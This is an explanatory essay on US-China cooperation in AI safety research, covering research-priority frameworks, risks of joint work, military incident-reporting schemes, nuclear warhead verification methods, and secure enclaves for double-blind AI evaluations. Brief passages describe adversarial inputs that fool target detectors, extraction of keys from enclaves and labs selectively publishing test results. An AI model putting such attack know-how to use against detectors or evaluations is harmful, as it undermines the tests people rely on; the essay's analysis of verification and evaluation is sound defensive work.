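The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference in April 2025 that brought together about 100 people from 11 countries, including Americans and Chinese. It divides the research into three parts:

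- **Assessment:** measuring what a system can do, how likely it is to cause harm and how much its developers can trust the measurements.
- **Development:** specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying the result.
- **Control:** monitoring a system in use, intervening when it misbehaves, and making society more resilient to failures.

The document also identifies work that competitors could share out of self-interest, much as rival aircraft makers exchange safety information. All three of its parts matter for military AI, since a navy needs to measure how often a drone boat ignores an order, build one that obeys, and be able to stop one that does not. But the document concerns general-purpose AI rather than weapons, and it comes with no budget or joint projects. Agreeing on a list of priorities is also much easier than agreeing to exchange test results.

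### The risks of working together

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a shared goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The November 2024 nuclear statement was coordination, and the British and American tests of OpenAI's o1 were collaboration. They also describe how joint safety research could harm a participant.

One danger is that safety research makes AI more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made chatbots better behaved and more useful. A government might fear that such research will give everyone more dangerous AI, or that it will help its rival more than itself. Bucknall and colleagues treat these as separate risks, because a country that is behind may not mind a general advance that the leader would want to prevent.

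The work might also expose secrets outside AI. Two countries that wanted to estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to a power grid would have to discuss how the grid works. Finally, a partner might use the project to cause harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues apply these questions to four areas of research. The table combines the two capability risks.

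| Research area | Advancing dangerous capabilities | Exposing sensitive information | Openings for hostile acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely when both sides already know the kind of fact they are checking | Possible, especially with chip designs or visits to data centres | A hidden flaw could let a cheat pass the check |
| Shared protocols | Very unlikely, because they record existing knowledge | Avoidable if they leave out national security details | Few, but a state can shape a standard to suit itself |
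| Infrastructure | Possible, because computers and software have many uses | Possible where it builds on national systems | Misuse of shared computers, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Possible, through techniques that bring out a model's best performance | Likely in tests of cyber or weapons knowledge | Possible when partners get access to models and test systems |

Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company says it used to train a model. Measuring this should not help anyone build a better model. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty worked on a similar principle. It let countries fly over each other's territory with certified cameras of an agreed resolution, so each government knew in advance how much detail its rival could see.

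Protocols look safer still because they mostly record what both sides already know. Examples include rules for reporting incidents and general standards for protecting a model's weights, without describing any one company's defences. Officials can also write a protocol without giving foreigners access to a working system.

Infrastructure and evaluations carry more risk, but some projects in both areas are harmless. Britain's Inspect software runs tests without revealing how a national laboratory protects its network. A test for false or biased answers needs no military secrets. Joint tests of dangerous abilities are harder, because testers try to get the best performance they can from a model. Simply asking a model to think step by step once improved results considerably, and a rival could use such a technique to make its own models more capable. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets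 a hostile developer measure its progress towards that ability.

### Where the ranking could be wrong

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are better suited to cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. They compare only the risks and leave the benefits to later research. A protocol that records what everybody knows is safe partly because it changes so little. A joint evaluation could be worth more than many such protocols if it found a dangerous flaw that neither country would have found alone.

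Verification also covers a wide range of methods. Checking a watermark on a generated image exposes almost nothing, but a device that measures how a chip is used may require detailed knowledge of the chip. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count its processors may notice how its owner protects them. Some hardware checks therefore belong with the riskier projects. Bucknall and colleagues discuss these dangers, so their conclusion is best read as applying to the safer kinds of verification.

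A verification tool is also of little use without an agreement to verify. China and the United States have not agreed on any measurable limit on AI, and no device can check whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision. But the research can come before the agreement. Joint nuclear measurements in 1988 helped the United States and the Soviet Union complete a treaty they had signed in 1974 but not ratified.

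Bucknall and colleagues note that governments and companies use standards bodies to advance their own interests, though the researchers consider Chinese misuse of the process an exception. The risk that a standard will serve one side's interests is greater in a military agreement, where a clause about when a drone must turn back could favour the country with more drones in the area.

Several of the paper's writers have a stake in cooperation. Saad Siddiqui, one of its two lead authors, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues that proposed verification research. Their stake does not invalidate the analysis, which discusses the risks at length. However, counter-intelligence officials might have ranked the same projects differently.

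Bessent's plan combines work on protocols with work on evaluations, since good practice on testing is a protocol for evaluations. Officials could agree on how long to test a model and how many attempts to allow while keeping the test questions secret. The international network of AI institutes, which does not include China, has already published much of the method they would need.

### Applying the questions to military AI

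Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed confidence-building measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Such measures are steps that rivals take to reduce mistrust and avoid accidental war without giving up weapons. Their proposals include talks between armed forces, openness about how each country tests its systems, areas that autonomous weapons may not enter, and strict human control over nuclear launches. The Lima statement of 2024 adopted the last measure in a general form.

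Horowitz and Scharre also suggested an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. Such an agreement needs common terms for reporting incidents. If one government reports every case in which an operator loses control of a drone, and the other reports only cases that cause damage, each will misinterpret a lack of reports from the other. The terms must also cover ordinary military software, because a targeting program that misidentifies a fishing boat as a warship might not count as an incident in a channel for "super intelligence".

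The value of a report depends on how honest it is. If *a* is the chance that an event was an accident before any message arrives, *r* the chance that the other side reports a real accident, and *f* the chance that it passes off an attack as one, then the chance of an accident after a report is

*ar*/(*ar* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

Suppose a Chinese drone boat rams an American one, and Washington considers an accident and an attack equally likely. If China would report an accident 80% of the time after a real accident (*r* = 0.8) and 20% of the time after an attack (*f* = 0.2), a report raises Washington's estimate of the chance of an accident to 80%, and silence lowers it to 20%. If China would send the same report in both cases, Washington learns nothing from it.

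Agreeing on terms would do little to advance either country's AI. A detailed incident report could expose a weakness, so reports should give the place, the type of system and whether the operator has regained control, but not the technical cause. The main risk of abuse is that one country sends a false alert to delay the other's response. Some of the security experts interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) expect AI to leave leaders less time to decide, so a message that passes through trade officials may arrive too late.

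The United States and China could agree on what a drone boat must do when it loses contact with its operator or meets a crewed ship, and on how many successful tests they require. A boat that fails on 1% of runs has just under a 5% chance (0.99^299) of completing 299 independent runs without a failure. Completing 299 runs without leaving its assigned area is therefore a fairly demanding test, provided that the conditions resemble real use. Each country could test its own boats and keep the detailed results to itself.

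Sharing test procedures carries more risk than agreeing on terms, because better testing improves weapons. A procedure for finding failures under GPS jamming would help China build boats that American jammers could not stop. The navies could avoid this by limiting the procedure to peacetime encounters, where each benefits if the other's boats behave predictably. They would still have to consider whether more reliable boats would encourage commanders to send out many more of them, as with the nuclear locks discussed earlier. Without an outside check, either country could also lie about its results.

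Joint work on methods for finding model weaknesses carries the greatest dangers. A program that finds inputs that fool a target detector can also be used to attack it, and the APRICOT experiments showed that attacks designed for one detector often disrupt others. A country's choice of what to test could reveal which systems it worries about. A joint team would also need access to working models, and a member could copy them or hide a flaw in the shared test software.

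Researchers could still cooperate on public models, because outsiders can already attack those. The Xi'an Jiaotong team that re-tested an American-funded defence did useful work without access to American military systems. Publishing separately in this way gives both countries some of the benefits of cooperation without a joint laboratory. For weapons in service, each government should do its own red-teaming and share at most a general warning about a flaw, and only after repairing it.

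### The American case against cooperation

American critics mainly fear that China will use cooperation to spy. In a White House memo, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Chinese organisations were stealing the most advanced American AI on an "industrial" scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Accusations of espionage also ended the nuclear laboratory exchanges of the 1990s. The risk of spying is a strong reason not to let Chinese researchers work on an unreleased model, but it matters much less when agreeing on the definition of an incident, which requires no access to any laboratory.

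Another objection is that China's army can use civilian research. China has an explicit policy of linking its civilian and military technology, and Chinese army researchers built ChatBIT on an open model from the American company Meta. A ban on cooperation would not have stopped them, because they needed no joint project. But the example is a reason for American officials to approve only exchanges they would be content for the Chinese army to read.

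Contact also benefits countries other than China. Bucknall and colleagues recall that Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, opened in 1998, greatly helped the Chinese technology industry. In 2015 a team there also introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks and were adopted by developers everywhere. An American who cares mainly about the gap between the two countries could still consider this a bad bargain, because a general gain in knowledge does not favor the United States.

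Critics also complain that openness is one-sided. American universities publish most of their work, while Chinese institutions may put papers through a secrecy review that outsiders cannot see. If American officials described their test methods and the Chinese replied with slogans, only China would learn anything. The two sides could reduce this problem by exchanging documents in stages, moving to the next stage only if both had contributed comparably to the last. According to Chow, former American officials argue that talks also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China would presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, so this argument works only if American officials plan carefully what they will disclose.

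Bessent wants to keep the American lead while also talking to China. He called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He also insisted that the human-control agreement had nothing to do with competition. A lead may well help with cyberattacks, but it cannot stop a badly tested Chinese drone from hitting an American ship. The incident channel could reduce that kind of danger.

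### Chinese suspicions

Chinese officials have reason to suspect that American talk of safety is tied to the effort to stay ahead in AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips and on Chinese use of them in foreign data centres. Bucknall and colleagues describe earlier chip controls as explicitly designed to protect an American advantage. Chinese officials can see a proposal to limit or monitor powerful AI as another way to protect that advantage.

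American officials can reply that a country may restrict sales to a rival and still want to avoid an accidental war with it, as the United States did throughout the Cold War. They would be more convincing if they began with obligations that burden both sides about equally, such as a promise to report drone accidents, which does not depend on who has more chips. A limit on computing power would matter far more to the country trying to catch up.

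China also worries about hidden controls in American technology, as Pakistan did with American nuclear locks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the chip maker Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers proposed fitting exported chips with location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them. This would help more with software than with finished chips, because a buyer cannot easily confirm that a chip matches its published design.

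Chinese-built equipment would avoid much of this mistrust, as Russian-built monitors did in the warhead programme with Sandia. It may also be necessary. Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own, so a check that worked only on American hardware would miss a growing part of China's computing power. But American inspectors would have to trust a Chinese device, and China would be reluctant to explain its chip designs to them.

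China is the weaker side, and a full account of its computing power or its drones' failures could show the Pentagon exactly where it is behind. Chinese officials may therefore prefer broad statements about human control to technical exchanges, even if they sincerely want to prevent accidents. The United States could test this by first offering a narrow exchange, such as sharing each navy's written rules for a drone boat that loses contact with its operator.

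## Joint tests that keep each side's secrets

Rivals would find it easier to exchange test results if neither had to show the other what it had tested. Nuclear arms control faces an extreme version of this problem. A future treaty might require a government to prove that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead before dismantling the warhead, but an inspector who measured it thoroughly would learn how to design one. Physicists have found partial solutions since 2007, and AI evaluators have begun to use similar ideas to test secret models with secret questions.

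### The British and Norwegian information barrier

In 2007, Britain and Norway began working together on checking warheads. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), this was the first such attempt by a state with nuclear weapons (Britain) and one without them (Norway). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented the team from using real weapon data.

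The team designed an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and reveals only an agreed answer. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from a container, and an electronic unit compares them with those of the material the host has declared. A green light means the declared material is there, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes the data.

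The host needs to know that the device cannot leak the measurement, and the inspector needs to know that no hidden switch turns the light green. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston call the first check certification and the second authentication. Joint design helps with both, since each country's engineers know what the device should contain. Britain and Norway each built a modular prototype from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, an inspector can ask the host to replace a module with a spare. The inspector can then examine the original for changes.

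For the first prototypes, the team used cobalt-60, a radioactive metal common in medicine and industry, in place of plutonium. The gamma rays from cobalt-60 reveal nothing about weapons, so the Norwegians could work on every part of the device.

### The exercises

The countries swapped roles for the main exercise, held at a mock weapons site in Norway in June 2009. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear state that was scrapping its last ten bombs, and British inspectors representing "Luvania" followed the dismantling of one. The hosts covered sensitive tools, supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and read the inspectors' notes before releasing them. The inspectors put seals on doors and containers. To stop the hosts from swapping the seals, the inspectors stuck glitter on each one, photographed the random pattern, and later compared it with a new photograph. The inspectors used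 the information barrier four times and got a green light every time.

The inspectors were highly confident that the same object had gone through the whole process. But they could not show that it had originally been a bomb, because a container of plutonium would have produced the same light. The team calls this the initialization problem. Nobody authenticated the hosts' equipment during the exercise either. Some seals also peeled off the painted walls, and at times there were too few hosts to watch all the inspectors.

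In December 2010 Britain hosted a stricter exercise at one of its Atomic Weapons Establishment sites, with Norwegians as the inspectors. The planners told the hosts to put security first. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012), the hosts refused to provide maps or explain how the containers were built, and they let four inspectors at a time into the storage building for at most 75 minutes. They also insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment.

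The Norwegians dealt with the last restriction by choosing seals at random. They took one set away to pull apart and set another aside for the container. Suppose that a host hides 5 doctored seals in a batch of 20 and the inspectors test 5. The chance that they find at least one is

1 − (15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17 × 11/16) ≈ 81%.

This works only if nobody can swap the remaining seals before use. The plan was to carry them in a clear plastic bag that both sides could see, but both lost sight of it at times.

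The inspectors left without a workable plan for future measurements because they knew too little about the container and the building to rule out a trick. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) concludes that a cooperative host helps, but that only clear procedures agreed in advance protect an inspection if either side's behaviour changes. A separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed that participants could easily lose confidence in the process, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

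The team moved from cobalt to plutonium in 2012, at a licensed site at Dounreay in Scotland. The device now checked whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium exceeded a threshold, without showing the ratio. The team used the measurements to improve the calculation, which it tested on standard samples in 2014. It remained difficult to decide what a red or green light would mean for an unknown object outside a laboratory.

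### A check that never measures the secret

An information barrier measures the secret and then hides it, so somebody may still find a way to read it. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid measuring the secret at all. Their protocol borrows from the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that Shafi Goldwasser helped to invent. With such a proof, one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

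Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in each bucket. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob cannot work out what that number was.

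A warhead test uses bubbles in place of marbles. The host sends a beam of neutrons through the object onto tubes of gel, where some neutrons turn tiny droplets into visible bubbles. The bubbles stay in the gel, so a tube can add up several exposures without electronics. Before the inspection, the host privately gives each tube a preload, which is just enough bubbles for a genuine warhead to bring the count up to an agreed total.

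In this example the agreed total is 1,000, and the fake lets more neutrons through to the second detector:

| Detector | Preload | Added by genuine warhead | Total | Added by fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 750 | 250 | 1,000 | 350 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |

A genuine warhead gives totals that vary randomly around 1,000, typically by about √1,000, or 32, so an excess of 100 is suspicious. The inspector could have generated totals like a genuine warhead's on a computer at home, and therefore learns nothing about the warhead from seeing them.

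A dishonest host could prepare a preload to suit the fake, in this case 600, 650 and 400, and every total would again be about 1,000. To prevent this, the host must bring two sets of preloaded detectors, one for the item under test and one for a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. The inspector then decides at random which set goes with which object. An honest host has nothing to fear, because the two sets are the same. A cheat has an even chance of a wrong pairing, in which the second detector shows about 1,100 for the fake and 900 for the reference warhead. If the host prepares new detectors for each round, the chance of catching the cheat after *n* rounds is

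1 − 2^(−*n*).

This is 50% after one round, 75% after two and about 97% after five.

The formula assumes that the test always detects a wrong pairing. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, allow for a chance β that random variation hides it. With one fake and one reference warhead, the host then escapes detection in a round with probability 1/2 + β/2. If β is 10%, that probability is 55%, and the chance of detecting the cheating within five rounds is about 95%.

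### Testing the method with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues ran the first experiment at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a hood to represent a warhead, and placed seven bubble detectors behind it. The agreed total for each detector was about 1,200 bubbles. They compared the correct arrangement with four altered ones. The score below measures how far the seven totals differed from the agreed number, and a genuine item should score about 7 on average.

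| Object under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine item would score at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Correct arrangement | 6.6 | 47% |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | 453 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added or removed | 133 and 88 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The method easily caught the larger changes. The result for the last change is less clear, because a rule strict enough to reject that item would also reject about one genuine item in 75. More bubbles or repeated tests would help detect it. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it supports the principle but does not show how well the method would work on a real warhead. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes a variant that measures the nuclear material more directly, but tests it only in simulations.

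In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the 2014 proposal and found more practical problems. They point out that the method proves only that objects are alike. This is the initialization problem again, because if the reference "warhead" were an empty container, every other empty container would pass. Inspectors could choose a reference from a deployed missile, but they would then have to guard it between inspections.

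A failed test can also reveal the secret. In the example above, if the neutron source never switched on, the detectors would still show 600, 750 and 400, and the inspector could subtract these from 1,000 to learn how the warhead absorbs neutrons. Small errors can reveal information over many tests. An alignment error that adds five bubbles to one detector can't be detected in a single test, but it would be detectable in the average of 400 tests, where the random spread falls to about 1.6 bubbles.

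As a precaution, Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, suggest that the two sides photograph the detectors without developing the film, and that the host then examine the detectors in private. If the detectors contain no secret, the host releases them, and the inspector uses the film to confirm that nobody has altered them. But if the host refuses to release them, the inspector cannot tell whether the cause was a technical fault or a fake warhead.

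### Secure enclaves for AI models

AI evaluations have to protect both the company's model and the tester's questions. A company will not hand over its model's weights, and a tester who sends questions to the company's servers risks having them end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models examined.

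A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. A joint test runs in four steps:

1. One side starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key.
2. The processor signs a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. Both sides compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on.
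3. The company sends its model and the tester sends the questions, both encrypted.
4. Both sides approve the test code. The enclave runs it, sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The nonprofit OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI institute, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The process took 28 minutes on a joint call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run. The British researchers could see how the model was built, which a company would not normally allow.

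Tests with real secrets followed in August 2026. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused safety prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI institute then tested the same model on private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls these the first such tests of a commercial model. AVERI received the model's answers and graded them itself, so the enclave released more than a score.

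The protection was incomplete. Secret code inside an enclave could in principle copy the test questions and send them out. OpenMined's software can prevent this by restricting secret code to a list of harmless operations, but Gemini relied on Google's own components, which the engineers found too difficult to replace, and AVERI accepted the risk. Google also ran the cloud and the service that checked the fingerprint. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which announced the pilot, says that Google cannot see the prompts, but the technical report shows that this depended partly on trusting Google. AVERI could reasonably trust Google that far, but a foreign ministry of defence probably would not.

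### A joint military test

Armed forces could use the same arrangement. Suppose Japanese troops will operate near Australian drones, and Japan wants to know whether the drones' target detector would mistake Japanese vehicles for enemy ones. Australia does not want to share the detector, and Japan does not want to share thermal images of its newest vehicles.

The two countries would start with surrogates for the secret images and detector. They could photograph hired trucks and retired army vehicles, run the images through a public detector, and correct the test code together. None of this would be secret, so they could publish the code and let outsiders look for mistakes. For the real test, Japan would send its own images into a secure enclave, and Australia would send in its detector. Both would receive only a pass or a fail.

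They would have to choose the pass mark in advance. With 630 images, each from a separate encounter, they might allow at most two mistakes. A detector that misjudges 1% of images would then pass about 5% of the time, while one that misjudges 0.1% would pass about 97% of the time. The rule suggested earlier for drone boats, no failures in 299 tries, would screen out the worse detector equally well, but the better one would fail about a quarter of the time.

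Australia could still submit a better detector than the one on its drones, much as a host could present the wrong reference warhead. To check, Japan could choose a few drones at random and ask Australian technicians to show that each drone's model has the same fingerprint as the one in the enclave. Japan would have to trust the equipment that displays the fingerprint, so both countries should supply some of it.

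### Limits of the method

Repeated tests can reveal a lot, even if each pass or fail reveals very little. If Japan could choose the images each time, it could learn in four tests at which of 16 fog levels the detector starts to fail. Negative guidance between weapons scientists can likewise reveal a lot through a few yes-or-no answers.

The detector's owner can also abuse repeated tests. If Australia could resubmit a detector with a 1% error rate ten times, on new images each time, it would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once by luck. Trask and colleagues cite a similar case from public AI rankings, in which a leading laboratory privately tested 27 versions of a model and published only the best. The partners should set the number of tests beforehand and record every result, including failures.

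The chips are harder to check. An enclave is secure only if the manufacturer has protected its keys and the software has no serious flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in a system that Meta built on AMD and Nvidia enclaves. Eight could have let attackers get around its privacy protections. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to the computers' memory. A government that hosts the test could do the same, so both sides would have to guard the computer throughout, as the British and Norwegians tried to do with their seals.

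Choosing a computer at random from several would protect against tampering with one of them, but not against the same back door in every chip. Trask and colleagues argue that the manufacturer's hidden software is identical for all customers, so a cloud operator cannot use it against a particular customer. This offers little protection if the feared attacker is the manufacturer's own government. Australia and Japan might both accept American chips, but China would have good reason to refuse them. Bubble detectors avoid this problem because they contain no electronics, but nobody has an equivalent for running an AI model.

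Tests on surrogates can miss the hardest problems. The 2024 pilot used GPT-2, which had only public code, so it could not show how to protect secret code, a problem the engineers did not fully solve in 2026. A detector that works well on retired trucks may fail on a new vehicle with a different heat pattern. A successful test on surrogates shows that the procedure works, but the partners still need to run it on the real system before they rely on the result.

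If the detector failed, Australia would know that something was wrong, but not what. The cause might be the shape of a Japanese vehicle, the weather in the pictures or a bug in the test code. Without the images, Australian engineers would struggle to repair the fault, and the drones would remain dangerous to Japanese troops. Japan could agree in advance to release the general type of failure, such as "side views at night", or to build a surrogate vehicle that causes the same mistake. Either would reveal a little about its vehicles, but Japan has the most reason to want the detector fixed.
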